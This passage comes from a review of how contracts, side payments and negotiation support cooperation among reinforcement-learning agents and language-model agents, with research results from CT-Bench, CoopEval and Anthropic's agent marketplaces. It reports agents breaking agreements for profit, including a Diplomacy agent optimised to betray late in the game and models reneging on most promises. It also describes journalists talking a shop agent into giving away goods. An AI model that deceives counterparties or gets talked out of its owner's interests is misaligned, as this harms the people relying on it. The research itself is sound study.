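Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, brought such contracts into reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error. A journal version followed in 2024. Their agents play a Markov game, which moves from state to state depending on what everyone does. A contract specifies a transfer of reward for every combination of state and actions, and it can include a payment on signing. The transfers always sum to zero. The augmented game adds a negotiation before play begins:

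1. One designated agent proposes a contract.
2. All the agents accept or reject it.
3. If everyone accepts, they play with the contract's transfers added to their rewards. Otherwise they play the original game.

The main theorem is that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the augmented game has the highest possible social welfare if the proposer can choose from a rich enough set of contracts. (Subgame perfection is the condition Rubinstein used to exclude empty threats.) The proposer can get at most the highest possible total payoff minus what the others would get without a contract, because otherwise someone would refuse. In the prisoner's dilemma, the highest total is 4 and Bob gets 1 without a contract, so Alice can get at most 3. She gets 3 by adding a signing fee of 1, paid by Bob, to the contract in the table. Since the proposer keeps everything above what the others would get without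 a contract, it does best by making the total as large as possible.

Bob now gets 1 whether he signs or not. If he refused whenever he was indifferent, Alice would lower the fee slightly. But she would have no best fee, since 0.999 is better for her than 0.99, and so on. So no equilibrium can depend on such a refusal.

The theorem assumes that every agent observes the full state and that the contract can depend on what everyone did. The set of contracts must include transfers of up to R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest reward for a single step and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, this limit is 100R. The theorem also requires that only one agent propose contracts. If several can, one may use its own contract to steer the game towards a state where it can demand more when another agent proposes, which can reduce total welfare.

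Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight agents. In Cleanup, agents earn rewards by eating apples, which grow only if someone removes waste from a river. Cleaning itself earns nothing, so the contract rewards agents for each piece of waste they remove. In Emergency Merge, an ambulance loses 100 points for every step it spends on the road, while each car ahead of it loses 1. An agreement that only prescribed actions would fail here because no driver gains by giving way, but the ambulance gains enough to compensate them all.

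Ordinary training on the augmented game worked well in the simple games but fell short in Cleanup with four or eight agents. This is probably because agents respond badly even to good contracts early in training, so the proposer learns to avoid proposing them. The team's own method, Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA), trains agents in two stages. For the first nine-tenths of training, it imposes random contracts and the agents learn to play under each one. It then freezes their play while they learn which contracts to propose and accept.

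In the three more complex games, MOCA almost always did at least as well as a central controller trained to maximise the total reward. The exception was a two-agent game of apple harvesting, where the agents rarely got in each other's way and did best without any contract. Matching the controller does not prove that MOCA found the optimum, since the controller's options multiply with every added agent and it may have learned poorly itself. In a public goods game, where players decide how much to pay into a common fund, MOCA did worse than ordinary contract training, especially with many agents. The researchers wrote the contracts by hand and left the agents only one number to negotiate, such as the payment per piece of waste.

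### Promises that need no consent

These contracts take effect only if everyone accepts them. Suppose instead that each player can make binding promises of payment alone, before both choose their actions. In 2005 Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie proved that this can reduce welfare, even in games that already had an efficient equilibrium. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, illustrate the problem with a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other:

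| Alice | Bob | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Swerves | Swerves | 0, 0 |
| Swerves | Goes straight | 1, 2 |
| Goes straight | Swerves | 2, 0 |
| Goes straight | Goes straight | −10, −10 |

The total payoff is highest if Alice swerves and Bob goes straight. But Alice can promise to pay Bob 20 in that case only. This promise works as a threat because she would then rather crash than swerve, so Bob has to swerve. Alice gets 2 instead of 1 and never pays anything, while the total falls from 3 to 2.

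One-sided promises can also prevent cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a lone defector gets 3.50 instead of 3, and Alice promises Bob 1.10 if she defects and he cooperates. She now prefers to defect whatever he does, and Bob prefers to cooperate because that gives him 1.10 instead of 1. Alice ends up with 2.40, more than the 2 she would get from mutual cooperation. If Bob has made promises of his own, she can cancel their effect by promising to return the same amounts. Bob can do the same to her. Since their combined payoff never exceeds 4, they cannot both get the 2.40 that each could secure alone, so no pair of promises can keep them both cooperating.

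Geffner and colleagues solve the problem by capping each promise and letting the players make many small ones, with everyone's consent needed for each further round. In one example, Alice gains 10 and Bob loses 3 if both join a project. Both get 0 if neither joins, and both lose 2 if only one does. With a single round of promises, Alice has no reason to offer Bob more than 1, since he would then lose 2 whether he joined or stayed out while Alice went ahead. With capped promises, Alice can promise 1 in each of six rounds, which leaves her with 4 and Bob with 3. If either deviates, they stop making promises and abandon the project. The cap keeps each promise too small to make abandoning the project irrational.

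Agents can also agree to share their rewards without specifying actions. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculate how much of their own reward players can keep while cooperation remains their best choice. In the prisoner's dilemma in the first table, defecting raises a player's own reward by 1 and lowers the other's by 2. If both keep a share s of their reward and give the rest to each other, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2(1 − s) ≥ s, so each can keep up to two-thirds.

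In larger groups, the share of its rewards that each player can keep depends on who benefits from whose cooperation. If each of ten players spreads the benefit of 2 equally over the other nine, and shares its rewards equally among them too, it can keep only 2/11, or about 18%. If the players form a ring in which each one's cooperation benefits only the next, as with the fruit traders, each can still keep two-thirds by sharing only with the player who helps it. A standard optimisation method finds the smallest transfers for any such game, but the number of conditions it must check grows exponentially with the number of players.

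### Language models in four dilemmas

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared contracts with other mechanisms for supporting cooperation among language models. They used four social dilemmas:

- the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs in the first table;
- a public goods game with three players;
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns;
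- the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers set prices and the cheaper one gains at the other's expense.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each was told to maximise its own points, and together they made more than 50,000 decisions.

One mechanism is a mediator, a program that chooses for any player who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone knows. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect for a player who delegates alone. Under this plan, delegating is never worse than choosing for oneself, and it requires no payments. For both mediators and contracts, each model wrote a proposal, and the models then voted on which one to use. A contract took effect only if every player also accepted it.

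The scores below are averages over all four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

| Mechanism | Average score | After switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of partners' past partners | 0.23 | – |
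| Reputation, partners' own records only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. Repetition worked fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma, with a score of 0.77, but scored only 0.33 in the public goods game. Contracts scored 0.84 and 0.88 in the same games. They did better than mediators largely because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. That difference disappeared once users switched to better models.

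Voting also helped, since a group needs only one good proposal. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least weakly dominant. In the trust game, only 50% to 67% of most models' proposals did so. The reputation results are harder to explain. Additional information about partners' past partners lowered the score, and the models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

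Theory does not predict such large differences. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if some outcome is better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium of the original game, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can achieve it under contracts, mediators, repetition or the fuller version of reputation. For repetition and reputation, another round must be likely enough. In each proof, players follow a plan that leads to the better outcome and return to the old equilibrium if anyone departs from the plan. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Alice's incentives are the same as when she considered keeping the kiwi, so another round must have a probability of at least 1/2, and the experiment used 0.8.

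Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. If Alice expects Bob to reject all contracts, accepting one changes nothing, so she may as well reject it and defect. Bob can reason the same way about her. This could also happen under the rules of Christoffersen and colleagues, which require everyone to accept. Their conclusion that every equilibrium is optimal therefore also requires assuming that agents accept a beneficial contract even if they expect someone else to reject it.

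### Agreements that agents can break

In all these experiments, the program makes the transfers automatically. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when nothing enforces an agreement. They used DeepMind's agents for the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for territory, negotiate before each turn and then move simultaneously. Two agents could agree to restrict their next moves, and they chose the terms by simulating the game and applying Nash's bargaining solution. When agreements were binding, negotiating agents won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not communicate.

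When agreements were not binding, agents that broke them whenever it seemed profitable won two to three times as often as those that kept them. Honest agents could respond by refusing further deals with an agent that had broken one, but punishing the offender with moves that reduced its chance of winning worked better. Where punishing agents were in the majority, they won more often than habitual offenders.

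Kramár and colleagues then optimised an agent to break its agreements at the best moment. Against six punishing agents, it kept 99.7% to 99.8% of its agreements and won only 1.0% to 1.7% more often than they did. Although the agent kept nearly all its agreements, the others could not have predicted a breach from its earlier record, because it usually broke agreements late in the game, when it had much to gain and they were too weak to retaliate. Punishing also disadvantages the punisher, which gives agents a reason to stop doing it, and the population of punishing agents was not completely stable.

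A contract with payments can deter a late betrayal if someone can collect the payments. Willis and colleagues suggest courts, smart contracts, or programs that inspect each other's code and then play for the agents. The enforcer must be able to tell who defected, and the defector must have enough to pay. Some losses are also hard to compensate. Tewolde and colleagues point out that a person who is emotionally attached to an item cannot transfer its full value by giving it away.

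### Unequal gains and harm to outsiders

In the theorem on formal contracting, the proposer takes the entire gain. Alice gets 3 and Bob gets 1, whereas Nash's solution would give them 2 each. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that designers who want a fairer division could limit the size of transfers, but this may reduce the total. Geffner and colleagues propose a default, such as an equal split of the gain, that applies when the players have no explicit agreement.

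The gains from contracts were also unequal across models in CoopEval. GPT-4o averaged 0.45 and Claude 0.56, while Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. In the public goods game, Claude averaged less than it would have if everyone had defected, although this figure is very uncertain. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

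People outside a contract can lose from it even when all its parties gain. Suppose two bookshops are in a prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means undercutting the other shop. The contract in the first table makes high prices the dominant choice and raises the shops' joint profit from 2 to 4. If their customers lose 3 as a result, the total for everyone falls by 1. This outcome would still be socially optimal as the theorems define it, because the definition counts only the players' payoffs.

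Dafoe and colleagues discuss this kind of collusion and warn that agents able to make credible promises can also make credible threats. They hypothesize that large and widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate will still do more good than harm, partly because improvements in coercion tend to cancel out when everyone has them. They also ask whether commitment devices that require several parties' consent favour cooperation over coercion. Such a requirement would have stopped Alice's threat to the other driver, but it would not protect the bookshops' customers, because the contract does not need their consent.

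## Language-model agents that negotiate and write contracts

In CoopEval, language models wrote contracts for games with only a few possible actions, and a program made the payments. An agent that buys or sells for its owner has a harder task because it must find a deal worth making, record the terms precisely enough to use later, and decide whether to keep its promises. Several experiments reported in 2026 test models on these tasks, and two of the experiments use real goods.

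### Crossing a board on promises

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduced a game called CT-Bench. Two players, Red and Blue, start in the top-left corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the bottom-right corner. Entering a square uses up one chip of its colour. The start and goal squares are green, and the other fourteen are half red and half blue. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has 2 green chips. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who fails to reach it scores nothing. The maximum combined score is 140, which the players get if both take a shortest route of six moves.

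The prompt tells each model to be selfish and to cooperate only if it gains. It also gives the best route for both players, so the game tests bargaining more than route-finding.

There are 3,432 ways to colour the board. Wyse and colleagues sorted them by whether each player could finish with its own chips, and drew 80 at random:

- 20 independent boards, where both players can finish alone;
- 20 mutually dependent boards, where each needs exactly two chips from the other;
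- 40 asymmetric boards, where Red can finish alone but Blue needs at least one red chip.

In the main version of the game, the players promise to pay for some of each other's moves. For example, Red might promise to pay for two red squares on Blue's route if Blue pays for two blue squares on Red's. When the time comes to pay, either player can refuse. A player who no longer needs help loses 5 points by keeping its promise and gets nothing back.

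The researchers also let the players negotiate a contract before the first move, in up to eight turns. They tested three kinds:

- A code contract lists which player pays for which square. A judge model drafts the list from the conversation, and both players must approve it. A program then transfers the chips automatically, and a player who has run out of the chips it owes scores zero.
- A plain-language contract covers the same kind of terms, but the conversation itself is the contract. At each move, the judge rereads it and decides whether the other player has to pay.
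- A points contract transfers up to 20 points from a player who finishes to the other player. It does not force anyone to pay for a move, but it can make helping worthwhile.

### What the contracts changed

In most of the tests, each model played against a copy of itself. The scores below are joint scores as a fraction of 140, averaged over all 80 boards.

| Model | Promises broken without a contract | No contract | Points | Plain language | Code |
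|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94% | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Mean | 32% | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Code contracts raised the mean from 0.77 to 0.89, but almost all of the gain came from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models. The other three already scored at least 0.84 without a contract and hardly changed. The average gain therefore depends on the choice of models, and none of the six is among today's leading models.

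Points contracts made almost no difference, with models breaking 30% of their promises, compared with 32% without a contract. In theory, payments of this kind can be enough. For example, a player who will receive 10 points when its partner finishes gains 5 by supplying the last missing chip. But a payment changes behaviour only if the agent works out which action it makes worthwhile, whereas a code contract works without this calculation because the program moves the chips.

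### Why plain-language contracts did worse than none

On the mutually dependent boards, both players finished in 61% of games when they had no contract, 79% when they had a code contract and 46% when they had a plain-language one. Wyse and colleagues attribute the drop with plain-language contracts to models relying too heavily on the contract they had just made.

Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, or 1.3 per player. Each player needed help with two squares, so most pairs still had to arrange something more during play. Pairs with code contracts proposed 3.0 further arrangements per game and accepted 1.4, while pairs with plain-language contracts proposed 1.4 and accepted 0.7. When a model declined to trade, it cited the contract in its written reasoning 94% of the time under plain-language contracts and 74% under code contracts. The models apparently assumed that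 their incomplete contracts were complete.

The judge does not seem to be at fault, since it made only three errors among the 1,155 moves it approved, though that count does not cover moves it wrongly refused. The two kinds of contract also differ in more than language. The code contract gives players a short list to check and approve, which makes a missing square easy to spot, while the plain-language version leaves them with a long conversation. A plain-language summary that both players had to approve might remove much of the difference, but the experiment did not include one.

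Most of these figures come from a single run per board. Across five runs of GPT-4.1 on each board, the share of games in which both players finished varied by 10 percentage points for plain-language contracts, but by about 3 or less for the other two kinds. The drop is probably real, because it also appeared in a version of the game where players exchange chips immediately. In that version, the joint score on mutually dependent boards was 0.93 without a contract and 0.64 with a plain-language one.

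A published transcript shows how confused the bargaining could be. Two copies of GPT-4.1, Red and Blue, played on a mutually dependent board. Red offered a red chip for a square that was actually blue. Blue corrected this, but then claimed it could finish without help, which is impossible on such a board. Red's prompt contained the information to refute this claim, but Red agreed with it and offered Blue an extra green chip.

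### When only one player needs help

Suppose Red can finish alone with 70 points and Blue needs one red chip to finish. If Red uses one of its chips for Blue's move, Red ends with 65 points and Blue with 75, which raises the total from 70 to 140. Red will want at least 5 points in return. Blue could use its own chips for two of Red's moves, but only if Red switches to a route with blue squares.

On asymmetric boards, no model reached an outcome without a contract that left both players better off than playing alone. With contracts, the models did so on 6% to 10% of these boards. Code contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% but did not significantly change Red's. The contracts gave both players the same number of squares in 49% of cases, even though Blue needed the deal far more. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models failed to plan the contract and the new route together, and defaulted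 to an even exchange.

Points contracts were much more one-sided. On 39% of the asymmetric boards, the contract gave something to only one player. In one negotiation, Red demanded all 20 points for a single red chip and settled for 18. Blue would still gain more than Red from this deal. If both players then took shortest routes, Red would end with 83 points, a gain of 13, and Blue with 57, a gain of 57. Nash's solution would give each a gain of 35, but Blue would have to give Red 40 points, twice the permitted maximum.

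Ultimatums worked well for Red, which gained 7.4 points on average from contracts in which it used one. GPT-4.1 as Red also did better when it could see Blue's position and chips during the negotiation, securing a net 12.9 points, compared with 5.1 when neither player could see the other's.

### A buyer who knows more than the seller

In the supply-chain study by Liang and Xu, only the buyer has private information. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for $60 and loses whatever it spent on unsold stock. Average demand is either 80 or 40 units. The buyer knows which, while the seller considers both equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and delay reduces the value of a deal, as in Rubinstein's model.

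Each unit sold adds $30 to the joint profit and each unsold unit subtracts $30, so the best order equals average demand. The joint profit is then about $2,160 with high demand and $960 with low demand. A buyer with high demand would like the seller to believe demand is low, because the seller would then expect less money. A buyer with low demand can prove it by asking for a small quantity, because a high-demand buyer would lose too many sales by ordering so little.

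Liang and Xu compare the models with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes the best moves available given its beliefs and updates those beliefs from the other's offers by the rules of probability. If the buyer opens, its offer reveals its demand, and the seller accepts at once. If the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts, while a low-demand buyer makes a counter-offer that the seller accepts in round two. The table compares these predictions with the results of 2,160 negotiations in which nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each played against itself.

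| | Equilibrium | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that end in agreement | 100% | 98.9% |
| Average number of rounds | 1.25 | 2.98 |
| Share of possible value, ignoring delay | 100% | 95.4% |
| Share of possible value after discounting | 96.4% | 66.2% |
| Buyer's share if the buyer is much less patient | 13% | 40% |
| Buyer's share if the buyer is much more patient | 91% | 71% |

The models found good deals but took too long to reach them. How much the delay reduced the value of those deals depends on the discount factors, which were as low as 0.4 per round. Liang and Xu treat the discounted figure as a stress test, since a round between two programs takes seconds in practice.

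Buyers that made the first offer behaved much as the theory predicts, asking for 78 units on average when demand was high and 42 when it was low. Sellers that made the first offer proposed about 60, the average of the two possibilities, which suits neither type of buyer. An order of 60 produces a joint profit of about $1,800 with high demand and $600 with low demand. High-demand buyers sometimes imitated low-demand ones, but they did so least when they were impatient, which is when, in equilibrium, they have the most reason to.

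The last two rows of the table show that the language models tend towards even splits. People also tend to resist unequal offers in experiments on Rubinstein's model, so the language models may have learned this from human text, but the study doesn't test that explanation.

Some weaker models accepted deals with an expected loss, although their prompts prohibited this. At least one side did so in 36% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20% of Qwen2.5-14B's, the only two models without a reasoning mode. The rate was 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, an average of 0.6% for the mid-tier models, and zero for the flagship models. Most of the errors came from buyers who overestimated their revenue. A message checker like Albayaydh and Zhao's would miss such errors, but an agent's owner can use ordinary code to calculate the expected profit before the agent accepts.

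### Markets with real goods

Companies already let agents negotiate. According to Liang and Xu, Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides more detailed evidence from a December 2025 experiment with 69 Anthropic employees.

Claude, Anthropic's language model, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent then had $100 to spend in a market on the messaging platform Slack. The agents posted items, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals without consulting their owners. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. The employees then met to exchange the goods. They rated the deals close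 to 4 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

Project Deal had no contract language and no escrow. The agents bargained on behalf of colleagues who had volunteered and would see each other again, so the project provides little evidence about how strangers' agents would keep their promises.

An agent can bargain well and still make a bad trade if it misjudges what its owner wants, as the duplicate snowboard suggests. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how well agents predicted their owners' preferences. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and agents traded the books for them after a five-minute chat about their tastes. Each employee also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with the owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short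 conversation, but it means that an agent could often trade away the book its owner preferred and count that as a gain. The market fell short mostly because agents had too little information about their owners' preferences, not because they traded badly.

Agents that sell to people face a different kind of pressure. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic had Claude run a shop in its office. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes a shop that did worse. Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded the shop's agent to give away everything it had, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. A minimum price enforced by ordinary code would have prevented both the below-cost sales and the giveaways, whatever the customers wrote.

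An agent can also negotiate too aggressively. Loupia (2026, *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*) reports that Anthropic is consulting law firms about how they represent a client without crushing the opposing party.

### Does the stronger model get better terms?

Project Deal secretly tested whether the choice of model affected the deals people got. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. For the same item, they got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers. The average price was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

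The owners didn't notice the difference, and rated the deals almost equally fair, at 4.06 for Haiku's and 4.05 for Opus's. Of the 28 people whom each model represented once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Liang and Xu also found that the stronger of two models from the same company did better. GPT-5.2 got 65% of the profit when selling to GPT-5-mini and 52% when buying from it. When the models came from different companies, the results depended more on each model's habits. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 67% on average when buying from the other two flagships, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller. These results show that models of similar standing can bargain very differently, but not that a weak model from one company can beat a strong one from another.

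That happened in CT-Bench. Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with Haiku 4.5 and with the much weaker Qwen3-30B on the mutually dependent boards. The table lists the first mover's average score first.

| Players | No contract | Code contract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Haiku 4.5 | 69.5, 60.5 | 60.0, 60.0 |
| Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 | 63.0, 70.5 | 60.8, 59.0 |
| GPT-4.1, Qwen3-30B | 0.0, 8.0 | 54.0, 47.2 |
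| Qwen3-30B, GPT-4.1 | 51.5, 3.2 | 65.2, 48.5 |

Without a contract, the model that broke more promises scored higher. Haiku kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1, which broke about a quarter of its own. When Qwen moved first, it let GPT-4.1 pay for its moves and then broke 96 of its 102 promises. Code contracts removed GPT-4.1's advantage over Haiku and let both players finish far more often in the games with Qwen. They also lowered the joint score of GPT-4.1 and Haiku from about 130 to 120, so a pair that mostly keeps its promises may do better without contracts.

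The newest study of the question is a Yale analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. Yale did not reveal which model did best in its 5 December announcement, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026).

Owners can also change their agents' instructions, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. In Project Deal, agents told to bargain aggressively did not get significantly better prices once Anthropic accounted for their owners' higher asking prices. In Project Swap, the choice of model also mattered more than the instructions. But MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that "warmer" agents did better in MIT's international competition. Liang and Xu also cite a 2025 study by Imas and colleagues in which results varied considerably depending on who wrote the prompt, even with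 the same model.

These findings may concern different kinds of instruction, since "negotiate hard" changes an agent's manner, while a discount factor changes the payoffs it calculates with. Stated patience was the strongest influence on how Liang and Xu's agents divided the profit. It accounted for 90% of the variation explained by the study's four main factors, but those factors together explained only 15% of all the variation. Each agent's prompt also included the other's discount factor, whereas an owner in an open market would first have to convince the other side that its agent was that patient.
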